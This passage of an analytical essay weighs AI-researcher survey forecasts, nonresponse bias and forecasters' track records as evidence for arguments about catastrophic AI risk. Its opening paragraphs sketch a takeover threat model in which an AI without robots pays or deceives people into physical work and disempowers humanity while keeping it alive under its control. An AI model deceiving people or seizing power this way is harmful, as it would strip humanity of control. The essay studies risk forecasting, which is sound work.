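The surveys could miss a dangerous system, such as an AI that can do a researcher's work but has no hands. A respondent who foresaw this AI in 2035, but expected robots to lag behind until 2070, should have given a late date for HLMI. Whether the AI could disempower humanity depends on how much its lack of hands would limit it. It could pay people to do physical work or deceive them into doing it, and it might design the robots it needed. But it would depend on people to keep its power stations and chip factories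 running, which would give them a way to resist. That dependence makes extinction a poor strategy for it, but disempowerment does not require extinction, since people could survive and do the manual work under its control.

The servant meets most of the conditions, even though it looks harmless. On Carlsmith's account, a system can be a planner even if it has objectives only when someone gives it a task. If its owner tells it to run a company for a year, it has to plan and act, and it will need to understand power to do so well. It satisfies P1 if it would succeed when told to disempower humanity. Its obedience matters later in the argument, because a system that does only what its users ask may never be misaligned. The remaining danger would be a person giving it a terrible instruction, and Dung treats such misuse as a separate route to catastrophe.

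A reader may see some truth in both arguments, and can then split the probability into two parts:

P(dangerous AI) = P(HLMI) × P(dangerous AI, given HLMI) + P(no HLMI) × P(dangerous AI, given no HLMI)

The aggregate forecast gives HLMI a 50% chance of existing by 2047. A reader might put the probability of dangerous AI by then at 60% if HLMI exists and 30% if it does not. The total probability is then 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.30, or 45%, which is close to the HLMI forecast because the two corrections nearly cancel out. With 90% and 50% the total would be 70%, and with 30% and 5% it would be 17.5%. None of the surveys provides these conditional probabilities, which have to come from an argument about what makes AI dangerous, such as Carlsmith's or Dung's.

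### Feasibility and deployment

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* distinguishes three things people may be forecasting: a technical capability, its deployment, and the transformation of society that follows. The argument's premises about arrival concern the first of these.

The AI Impacts questions fit arguments about feasibility well, but not perfectly. The definition of full automation of labor (FAOL) requires only that suitable machines "could be built". High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), however, is defined by what machines can do, and AI Impacts describes the answers as probabilities of HLMI "existing". A respondent might reasonably have given the year in which someone finishes building HLMI, which could be some time after it became possible.

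The cost requirement is also stricter than the arguments need. HLMI has to be cheaper than human workers, but a government might pay ten times a scientist's salary for a machine that outdid every scientist. Dung's notion of capability sets aside determined efforts to stop the technology, so a respondent who expects governments to ban the most advanced research should give HLMI a lower probability but should not lower their credence in P1. All of these differences make the survey forecasts somewhat too late for the premise.

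LEAP's question comes closer to requiring deployment, because the system must be commercially available. A dangerous system that a laboratory kept for its own use would not count, even if it could do everything on the list.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", but the survey question asks only about feasibility. A reader who accepted that description could dismiss the much later FAOL date as a forecast of how slowly employers will adopt AI, which is irrelevant to whether dangerous AI is possible. If respondents also confused feasibility with deployment, which is easy to do, the reader would be right to discount the date, but because respondents misread the question, not because it asked about deployment. If they followed the instructions, the FAOL date is a forecast of capability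 and counts against an early arrival.

### Removing the no-disruption condition

The HLMI forecasts are conditional on there being no major disruption to science, a condition that P1 doesn't include. Dung accepts that a nuclear war or similar disaster could prevent powerful AI from being feasible by 2100, and that readers should lower their confidence in P1 accordingly.

To remove the condition, a reader needs two more numbers: the probability of a major disruption before the date in question, and the probability that AI arrives in spite of it. Suppose the chance of arrival is 70% without a disruption, the chance of a disruption is 10%, and the chance of arrival after a disruption is 20%. Then:

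P(arrival) = 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.63 + 0.02 = 0.65

The correction here is five percentage points, which is the 10% probability of a disruption multiplied by the 50 points by which it would lower the forecast.

It can be much larger. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) treats war, pandemics and economic depression as a separate obstacle in its forecast of AGI. An event that happens once a century has a chance of about 20% in any twenty years, and the chance that at least one of five such events happens is about 63%. If each counted as a major disruption, and one or more of them reduced the chance of arrival to 20%, the 70% in the example would fall to about 39%.

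But disruptions that common are usually not so damaging. The same essay says that such an event might delay AGI by only a few years. That matters a lot for a deadline of 2043 because, according to the essay, AGI that met the deadline would most likely arrive close to it. It matters much less for a deadline of 2100. In Adamczewski's recalculation, the HLMI curve rises from 50% in 2047 to 80% in 2110, or about half a percentage point a year, so a five-year delay would lower the figure for 2100 by only two or three points. The disruptions that matter for P1 are those that would set science back by decades. Readers have to estimate their probability from evidence about war and other catastrophes, on which AI researchers have no special authority.

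The correction applies to HLMI in both the AI Impacts surveys and Müller and Bostrom's, but not to FAOL. The FAOL forecasts may already allow for disasters, so correcting them could count the same risk twice.

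## Who answered and who did not

In October 2023 AI Impacts sent its survey to 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people replied. The published dates fairly represent what researchers at leading venues thought if the other 15,681 had similar expectations, but they are too early if many of those people ignored the invitation because they thought human-level AI was very far off.

### Response rates

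The response rate for the AI Impacts surveys has fallen each time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a rate of 21% for 2016. The rate fell to 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* had a 20% response rate in 2019, but many respondents skipped the questions about dates, so its main forecasts come from only 11% of the people contacted. Müller and Bostrom got 31% overall, but the rate varied widely among their four groups.

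| Survey | Contacted | Replied | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 549 | 170 | 31% |
| – conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| – conference on the philosophy of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| – most-cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| – Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
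| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | About 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |

A 15% response rate is ordinary for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis by Hamilton of 199 surveys, which had a median response rate of 26%. Rates tended to fall as more people were invited, and the expected rate was about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Some other surveys of AI researchers had lower response rates. O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%, and a 2022 survey of authors at computational linguistics conferences got 5%.

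Asking in person seems to work better. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), researchers approached randomly chosen people at AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and emailed a link to those who agreed to take part. Of the 406 people who gave an address, 164 (40%) finished the survey. But that rate leaves out everyone who said no at the conference, so it overstates how well the method works.

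### How much bias a low rate allows

A low response rate is not in itself a bias. If an organiser drew a thousand names by lottery from a million people and all thousand replied, their average opinion would be very close to the average of the million. Bias arises when people's opinions are connected with whether they reply. For an average answer, its size is:

bias = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

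If 15% of the people surveyed respond, a difference of ten percentage points between respondents and nonrespondents biases the result by 8.5 points. If 65% respond, a difference of thirty points biases it by 10.5 points. So a survey with a higher response rate can be more misleading if its topic strongly affects who replies.

The response rate limits how large nonresponse bias can be. If 15% of the people contacted respond and half of the respondents hold a view, the share of everyone contacted who hold it could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%.

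To reach the lower limit, everyone who held the view would have to reply, compared with about 8% of everyone else. More moderate differences are easier to believe. If a share *s* of respondents holds a view, and people who hold it are *k* times as likely to reply as people who do not, then:

true share = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

| Share of respondents with the view | True share if they are twice as likely to reply | True share if they are three times as likely | Possible range at a 15% response rate |
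|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67% | 57% | 12% to 97% |
| 50% | 33% | 25% | 7.5% to 92.5% |
| 20% | 11% | 8% | 3% to 88% |

Average probabilities shift less than shares do, because most people are not certain either way. If half of the respondents give HLMI an 80% chance by 2047 and the other half give it 20%, the average is 50%. If the optimists were twice as likely to reply, the true average is 40%. On the 2023 curve, a ten-point correction would delay the 50% date from 2047 by perhaps ten or twenty years. That would matter a great deal for a premise dated 2050 but much less for one dated 2100.

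In Müller and Bostrom's survey, some groups were much more willing to reply than others. Müller had organised the philosophy conference, and the two men had organised or hosted the AGI conferences, so those groups knew who was writing to them. The Greek association's members probably did not, and they received the request through a mailing list instead of individually. People from the AGI conferences made up 20% of those contacted but 42% of those who replied, while the Greek researchers went from 46% to 15%. The median 50% date was 2040 for the AGI group and between 2048 and 2050 for each of the others, so without the AGI group the overall median would have been 2048 or later instead of 2040.

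### What AI Impacts did about it

AI Impacts tried to attract people who had no special interest in the topic. In 2023 it first invited two pilot groups, each with 5% of the addresses, and offered one of them $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone, though $50 is presumably a stronger incentive for a student than for a well-paid company researcher. It also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders.

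The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". This made it harder for people to decide whether to respond based on their opinions about AI, but some could still have done so, because the emails named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys. Grace and colleagues accept that recipients were increasingly likely to know about the survey already.

Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, all but 492 answered at least one question. Even if those 492 all left because they were sceptics, counting them would lower support for a view held by 50% of respondents to 42.5%. Among those who answered at least one question, 95% finished, up from 73% in 2022, and the average opinion question got an answer from 96% of those who saw it. In its 2025 reply to critics, AI Impacts argues that if many people had refused because they expected questions about human extinction,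 more would have left when they reached those questions. This is some evidence, but someone ten minutes into the survey has a $50 reason to finish it, so they might stay despite objections that would have led them to ignore the invitation email.

Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. They found several differences:

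- People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- Women were 66% as common, though they made up only about a tenth of either group.
- Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted.
- People in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average.

The earlier surveys also over-represented junior researchers. In 2016, non-respondents averaged 4,528 citations and 11.1 years in the field, compared with 2,741 citations and 8.6 years for respondents. Grace and colleagues called such differences small, but they seem larger than that. In 2019, respondents had also published less influential work than non-respondents and were more likely to be academics.

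These differences bias the forecasts only if the groups forecast different dates, and mostly they don't seem to. In 2023, neither citations nor time in the field had a statistically significant effect on forecasts of HLMI. However, each comparison split roughly two hundred people into four groups, the smallest with 36 members, so it could have missed a difference of several years.

Few enthusiasts seem to have taken part. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they had thought about the timing of HLMI, only 7.6% chose the top answer, "a great deal". If that 7.6% had all been certain of HLMI by 2047, removing them would lower the average probability of HLMI by that year from 50% to about 46%. The next answer down, "a lot", was for people who had thought enough to have their own views. About 40% of respondents chose one of the top two answers to a parallel question about the social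 impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so people who already had opinions were a sizeable group.

### What the checks cannot detect

Respondents and non-respondents can look alike in public records and still hold different views about AI. Of two researchers with the same age, laboratory and citation count, one might answer the survey because she finds human-level AI fascinating, while the other deletes the email because he thinks it is nonsense. A comparison of their public records would not reveal this difference. In the first survey, nearly four times as many people did not answer as did. Grace (2017) acknowledged in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that, as for the non-respondents' views, "we don't know".

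The direct remedy is to get some non-respondents to answer. Müller and Bostrom chose 28 at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email. Three answered and 25 still refused. The two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, while the one from the philosophy conference put the 50% date 55 years later than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, but three people are too few to settle the matter.

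For the 2019 survey, the organisers wrote again to all 352 people who had answered in 2016, and could match 49 of the replies to earlier forecasts. In 2016 those 49 people had together given HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2062, compared with 2058 for the whole 2016 sample. The people who did not reply the second time had therefore, if anything, expected HLMI slightly earlier. A four-year difference in so small a group may be chance. All of these people had also answered once, so the comparison is no evidence about people who never reply.

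In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't taken part. Twelve did, out of tens of thousands, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. AI Impacts thinks such refusals could conceivably account for about 10% of non-respondents, and that even then the effect would be small. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose 50% of respondents in 2023 held some view, a tenth of non-respondents were refusers who all rejected it, and the other non-respondents were like the respondents. The share holding the view among everyone invited would then be about 46%. The 10% estimate is little more than a guess, though. AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 and measuring how their answers differ, which would be a far better test.

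### The critics' case

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined a survey invitation in 2023 after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly objected to questions that told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be built, which not every AI researcher takes for granted. Hubert Dreyfus had earlier refused to take Müller and Bostrom's survey, calling it biased and "a waste of time".

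Dietterich's objection applies mainly to the questions about consequences. The questions about dates did not assume that HLMI would arrive, and a respondent could write "never" or give a probability of zero. But a sceptic who declines the survey because of the questions about consequences does not answer the questions about dates either. If people who doubt that HLMI will be built are more likely to decline, the estimated dates will be too early and so favour the arrival premise.

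AI Impacts replies that few people can have behaved this way. The invitation did not mention that the survey asked about risk, and those who opened the survey could see at most three pages before they had to answer something. Only the third page mentioned extinction. This argument is persuasive for people unfamiliar with the survey, but less so for prominent researchers like Dietterich, who compared the questions with those of "previous years" and evidently knew what to expect.

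AI Impacts concedes that people who work on AI safety were probably more likely to take part, since some wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation, but it argues that there are too few of them to matter. It found that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the full sample.

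That check is about risk. For dates, Grace and colleagues compared respondents by region, seniority, citations and venue, but did not report a comparison by amount of thought, though the published data allow one. Their tables on risk are also inconsistent. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot or a great deal about social impacts gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, so their median must be above 10%. Another table gives a median of 5% for respondents who had "thought more".

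Other critics pointed to the organisers' connections to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and counts AI risk among its priorities. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other supporters of the movement. It replies that funding for such work is easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone. It also says that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on that and then bias the results on purpose.

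This answers a charge of deliberate distortion, but a funder can also influence a survey by choosing to support people who already share its concerns, which could affect the questions they ask. Such an influence is hard to see in the questions about dates. AI Impacts published the 2116 date for FAOL alongside the much earlier date for HLMI, although the later date is awkward for anyone arguing that the matter is urgent. The funding does affect how independent the evidence is, because Open Philanthropy supported the 2016 survey and also published Carlsmith's report, which cites that survey as a check on its forecast.

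The machine learning researcher Tim van Erven took part in the survey and later regretted it because he thought it encouraged baseless speculation about extinction. His answers are in the data, so his complaint is about the value of the questions rather than who replied.

### Who counts as an AI researcher

Even a 100% response rate would show only the opinions of the people invited. AI Impacts invites researchers who have recently published at leading venues, a clear rule that keeps the organisers from picking people they agree with. However, this rule counts a student with one co-authored paper the same as the head of a laboratory, and it omits researchers who have stopped publishing or whose employers keep their work secret.

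Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that the 2023 survey still left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She received an invitation but ignored it because she generally does not answer strangers who email her asking for more work. She told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract junior people and those who are keen to be heard. The citation figures support her point about junior people, but they cannot measure what she thought was lost, "the amount of wisdom" in the answers.

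Surveying a wider group of researchers has so far changed the HLMI date very little. When AI Impacts added four venues in 2023, the 50% dates from authors at the old and new venues differed by about three months for HLMI and six years for FAOL. In 2017 Toby Walsh asked a broader group a nearly identical question about HLMI. The median 50% date was 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, while Grace and colleagues give 2057 for the machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016. These groups are all technical, so their agreement does not show what ethicists, economists or historians of technology would say.

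The under-representation of industry may matter more. People at the companies that build the most advanced systems see results before anyone else, which might make them better informed. They also have a financial and personal stake in rapid progress. A survey that included more of them would be more representative, but it is unclear whether it would be more accurate.

### Earlier dates from researchers educated in Asia

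The largest known difference between groups is geographical. In 2016, respondents with first degrees from Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America gave it the same chance within 74 years. The median was 28 years for China and 76 for the United States, the two countries with the most respondents. Grace and colleagues used the place of the first degree as a stand-in for country of origin, and many of the Asian-educated respondents were working elsewhere.

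In that survey, researchers educated in Asia and in North America nearly agreed about truck driving, which both groups expected machines to be able to do in 10 to 11 years. They disagreed about the more remote and abstract prospect of automating all occupations, for which the median was 104 years among the Asian-educated and 169 among the North American-educated. People who read the same papers and attend the same conferences presumably have much the same technical evidence, so the gap suggests that something else, perhaps general attitudes to technology or a different reading of the question, strongly affected the distant dates.

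Researchers educated in Asia have continued to give shorter timelines. In 2019, their timelines were 49% shorter than those of researchers educated in North America, though this difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for question format. In 2023, they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all other respondents combined.

People in Asia were less likely to reply in 2023, and this bias makes the published date slightly too late. About 39% of those who answered the HLMI question and gave a region had studied in Asia. If people in Asia had replied at the average rate, the figure would have been about 46%. Multiplying those seven extra percentage points by the 11-year gap between the two groups' forecasts would make the date less than a year earlier. Even a population that was 70% Asian-educated would make it only three or four years earlier, much less than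 the difference between the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats.

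## Whether AI researchers are good at forecasting AI

Even if every AI researcher answered a survey, their forecasts would be little evidence about the future if they were unrelated to when AI arrives. Some of their forecasts are now old enough to check. Researchers expected progress in mathematics to come decades later than it did, and progress in some physical tasks to come sooner than it did. Their forecast date for HLMI also changed by thirteen years in little more than a year.

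### What a forecaster needs to know

Forecasting advanced AI takes knowledge of how present systems work and where they fail. It also takes skill at turning evidence into calibrated probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if, of all the events she thinks 70% likely, about 70% happen. Forecasters also need some understanding of money and institutions, because progress depends on chip prices, investors' patience and government decisions.

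AI researchers have the technical knowledge, but they think that progress in AI also depends heavily on other things. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked them, for each of five inputs, how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with only half as much of that input. Respondents thought that a slower fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress the most. They expected smaller effects from halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms. Their answers imply that forecasting AI partly requires forecasting the economics of chips, which few of them study.

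Knowing a subject doesn't guarantee well-calibrated forecasts about it. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock checked tens of thousands of forecasts by 284 specialists in politics and economics against what happened. The specialists did little better than well-read amateurs, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed to trust it only when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters get such feedback, since they find out the next day whether it rained.

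AI researchers don't get feedback on their forecasts of distant dates. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five years, so hardly any respondents can have seen a twenty-year forecast succeed or fail. Even short-term forecasts may never be clearly proved right or wrong. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, the median respondent in 2018 thought that machines could feasibly do 21.5% of paid human tasks at the time and 40% within five years. Those five years ended in 2023, but there is no agreed way to count the tasks.

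The usual reply is that nobody else is better placed to forecast AI. Grace and colleagues accept that specialists often forecast badly and that there is no established method for questions like these, but they think researchers' experience of how AI has developed makes them among the best people to ask. This argument has some merit, because Tetlock's specialists forecast elections and wars, whereas computing power and test scores have followed fairly smooth trends that people who work with them every day may be able to extend. The general case against experts is an initial reason to doubt AI researchers' forecasts, but their own forecasting record may strengthen or weaken that doubt.

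### Old predictions and the 25-year rule

The oldest forecasts do not inspire confidence. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. The predictions contradicted one another badly, and the most common ones put its arrival 15 to 25 years after they were made.

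Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but they had used the wrong column of data to identify the experts. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Grace pointed out that the column actually recorded how each person had arrived at a date, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Even with the right column, finding that the two groups gave similar dates could not have shown that they were equally accurate, because most of the dates had not yet passed. Critics still repeat the finding. According to the website BreezyScroll, the philosopher Émile Torres responded to the 2023 survey by saying that polls of AI experts "don't have a good track record", and the site supports this with a 2012 finding that experts were no more accurate than the public.

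The surveys mostly don't fit the old saying that AI is always about 25 years away, though the clustering of predictions at 15 to 25 years does. In surveys since 2009, the date by which respondents gave human-level machines a 50% chance of existing has ranged from 24 to 45 years away, and the dates for full automation of labor were much later. The date in *Forecasting AI Progress*, which used answers from 2019, was 41 years away. In the 2018 survey, it was exactly 25 years away for machines able to do 90% of human tasks, but 50 years away for 99%.

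One likely reason for the difference is that Armstrong and Sotala collected public statements. Someone who expects human-level AI in eighty years has less reason to write an article about it than someone who expects it in twenty. A survey reaches people who would never have volunteered a date. So the saying may fairly describe published predictions without being true of researchers in general.

### Mathematics came decades early

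The AI Impacts surveys offer a better test because respondents gave dates for narrow tasks as well as for HLMI. Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year if it chose to. An actual success therefore shows that the task was feasible by then, and possibly earlier.

Respondents' forecasts were least accurate for mathematics. Grace and colleagues reported that in 2016 respondents gave AI even odds of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for North American undergraduates, by about 2050. By 2023 they expected this within ten years. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90.

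Researchers expected research mathematics to take far longer. In 2023 they gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems fit for a top journal within 22 years, by about 2045, and of solving a long-standing open problem within 27 years, by about 2050, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel some twenty years before it could do either. When AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, the median date for the open problem was about 2054, according to the writer Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though Todd writes that formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The survey had asked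 about solving only one, so researchers' dates for solving an open problem were decades too late even if the Navier–Stokes solution fails.

The question about theorems is harder to score than the one about an open problem. It requires AI to both think of and prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously", so solving a famous problem that someone else posed doesn't count. Still, a respondent who predicted the two achievements for 2045 and 2050 can hardly have expected hundreds of solved problems in 2026.

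An early arrival does not by itself refute a forecast with a 50% date, since half of all such events ought to come early. What counts is how early. Suppose, for simplicity, that a forecast follows an exponential curve. If the 50% date is 30 years away, the chance of arrival within 22 months is:

1 − 2^(−1.83/30) ≈ 4%

A calibrated forecaster should see a surprise of this size about once in 25 forecasts. The combined forecast may have been somewhat higher, because a few respondents surely expected an early solution. But people who were more optimistic about AI than these researchers also missed it. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median LEAP expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance by 2040 on an easier question, which also counted AI substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google,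 did predict rapid success, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Researchers also seem not to have known exactly what AI could already do. In October 2023, the tasks with the earliest 50% dates were writing simple Python code, such as a sorting program, and writing a good high-school history essay. Both dates were still in the future, although ChatGPT had been doing very similar tasks for most of a year. This may be partly because a few late answers made the combined dates later, or because respondents read the questions strictly. The essay, for example, had to pass plagiarism detectors.

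### Driving and laundry came late

Forecasts that were too early mostly concern machines that have to act in the physical world. In 2016, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of folding laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee by about 2022. In 2023, respondents still put the 50% date several years in the future.

Truck driving is similar. Respondents in 2016 gave a date of 2027, but those in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, and driverless trucks began commercial runs in Texas in 2025. That is still far short of doing a truck driver's whole job better and more cheaply than the driver, on any road and in any weather. The 2016 forecast could still turn out right, since 2027 has not arrived yet.

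| Task | 50% date (survey) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | About 2050 (2016); by 2033 (2023) | Reached by 2025 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | About 2050 (2023); about 2054 (2024) | Reached by October 2026 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 (2016) | Reached by about 2023 |
| Fold laundry like a store employee | About 2022 (2016) | Still years away according to the 2023 forecast |
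| Drive a truck | 2027 (2016) | Some driverless routes, but not the whole job |

Some well-known individual predictions have also been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five whose deadlines have passed. The only one that came true was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failures include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site names no author and picks high-profile predictions, so one in five is not a success rate for AI experts. But Hinton is among the most distinguished researchers in the field, and his mistake fits the same pattern as the laundry and truck forecasts, since reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job.

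Researchers have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and overestimated it in some kinds of practical work, so a reader can't correct their forecasts by moving every date in the same direction.

### Researchers and superforecasters

Superforecasters have often predicted AI progress less accurately than AI researchers, which suggests that a lack of forecasting skill may not fully explain researchers' errors. The Forecasting Research Institute found in September 2025 that both groups' forecasts from a 2022 tournament had underestimated progress on three benchmarks, or standard tests for AI: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading long texts). Experts had given the results that AI achieved a 21% to 44% chance, while superforecasters had given them 7% to 20%. Experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad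 by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%.

Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before, and they are slow to believe in dramatic change. This approach works well for elections and wars but badly when a technology is improving faster than it used to. In that situation, the experts' technical knowledge seems to have helped a little.

Experts and superforecasters are now closer together in their forecasts. LEAP's organisers report that the two groups usually give similar forecasts, though where they differ the experts tend to expect more progress. Sometimes the experts expect less, as they did in April and May 2026, when the organisers asked when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

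On a related question, AI nearly reached the level forecast for the end of 2026 while the survey was still open. Panelists predicted the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by then. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Less than three weeks later, on 8 May, the evaluation organisation METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes.

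A missed forecast can look worse than it is when the benchmark is small, because a couple of problems can change the score a lot. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on a hard programming test, a result the median LEAP expert had not expected until the end of 2030, but that meant solving only 5 of 15 problems. Earlier models had solved only one problem each, but a reader of the institute's report pointed out that together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added just two to the total.

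A different group did much better. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey of 421 people that ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and asked about the year ahead. The research group Epoch AI later helped to score it:

| Question about the end of 2025 | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
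| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

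Most of the respondents had come through a newsletter and social media posts, so they were not a sample of AI researchers, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. OpenAI also announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so those who answered late had a much easier task. Even so, the table suggests that informed people can forecast test scores a year ahead fairly well. The respondents did worse at forecasting AI's effects outside the laboratory. Even this enthusiastic group expected only about half of the actual revenue, and it overestimated how much the public would worry.

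Todd judged forecasters more harshly when he looked at the eighteen months up to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. He said he had underestimated it too. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed that in July. Most forecasters did correctly expect no large effect on employment or economic growth so far.

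Todd gives company leaders good marks, but AI Forecast Ledger counts as failures Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. Todd gives credit if something that leaders promised in six months happens within eighteen, whereas the site counts any missed deadline as a failure. Todd's standard is more useful for someone who wants to know whether AI will arrive this century, because a delay of a year hardly matters to that question.

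His ranking has a weakness, though, because a dozen correct forecasts from a period of fast progress may amount to little more than one correct guess that progress would be fast. When AI improves quickly, scores in mathematics and programming rise together and revenue tends to follow, so anyone who expected fast progress will do well on every question. If progress had stalled in 2025, the same scoring would have put the superforecasters on top and the company leaders at the bottom.

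### Whether the HLMI date is wrong too

Even if researchers' forecasts for mathematics were decades too late, their 2047 date for HLMI need not be. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so it arrives only when they can do the hardest one. Suppose that AI masters house wiring in 2040, research mathematics in 2045 and surgery in 2047, and that these are the last tasks left. HLMI then arrives in 2047, and it would still arrive in 2047 if AI mastered mathematics in 2026, because surgery would still take until then.

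The HLMI date therefore depends most on the slowest tasks, which may well be physical. For physical tasks, the clearest forecasting errors so far have been dates that were too early. A reader who looked only at the forecasts for laundry and trucks might conclude that 2047 is also too early.

One reason to think the mathematics does matter is that respondents have consistently put research mathematics very close to HLMI. The 2016 survey put publishable theorems at about 2060 and HLMI at 2061, and the 2023 survey put them at about 2045 and 2047. Researchers apparently thought that a machine able to do original mathematics would be able to do nearly everything else. If that was part of why they put HLMI so far away, they now have less reason to do so.

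The best answer to this is that mathematics turned out to be a special case. A computer can check a proof, so developers can let a model attempt millions of problems and reward it whenever it succeeds. They can't train a model to do surgery this way, because it would have to attempt millions of operations on patients. On this view, the early success in mathematics shows that researchers misjudged which tasks were hard for machines, but it is weak evidence about the remaining tasks.

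The other reason is that AI able to do research could speed up progress elsewhere, including in robotics. In *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), Croxton reports on experts who think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is already speeding up research and may create a runaway loop. Grace and colleagues put a similar argument to the 2023 respondents, asking whether AI that did nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was "about even chance". But the respondents expected AI to do a researcher's whole job only long after HLMI. If AI is taking over much of that job earlier than they expected, their own answers are some reason to expect HLMI sooner than they forecast.

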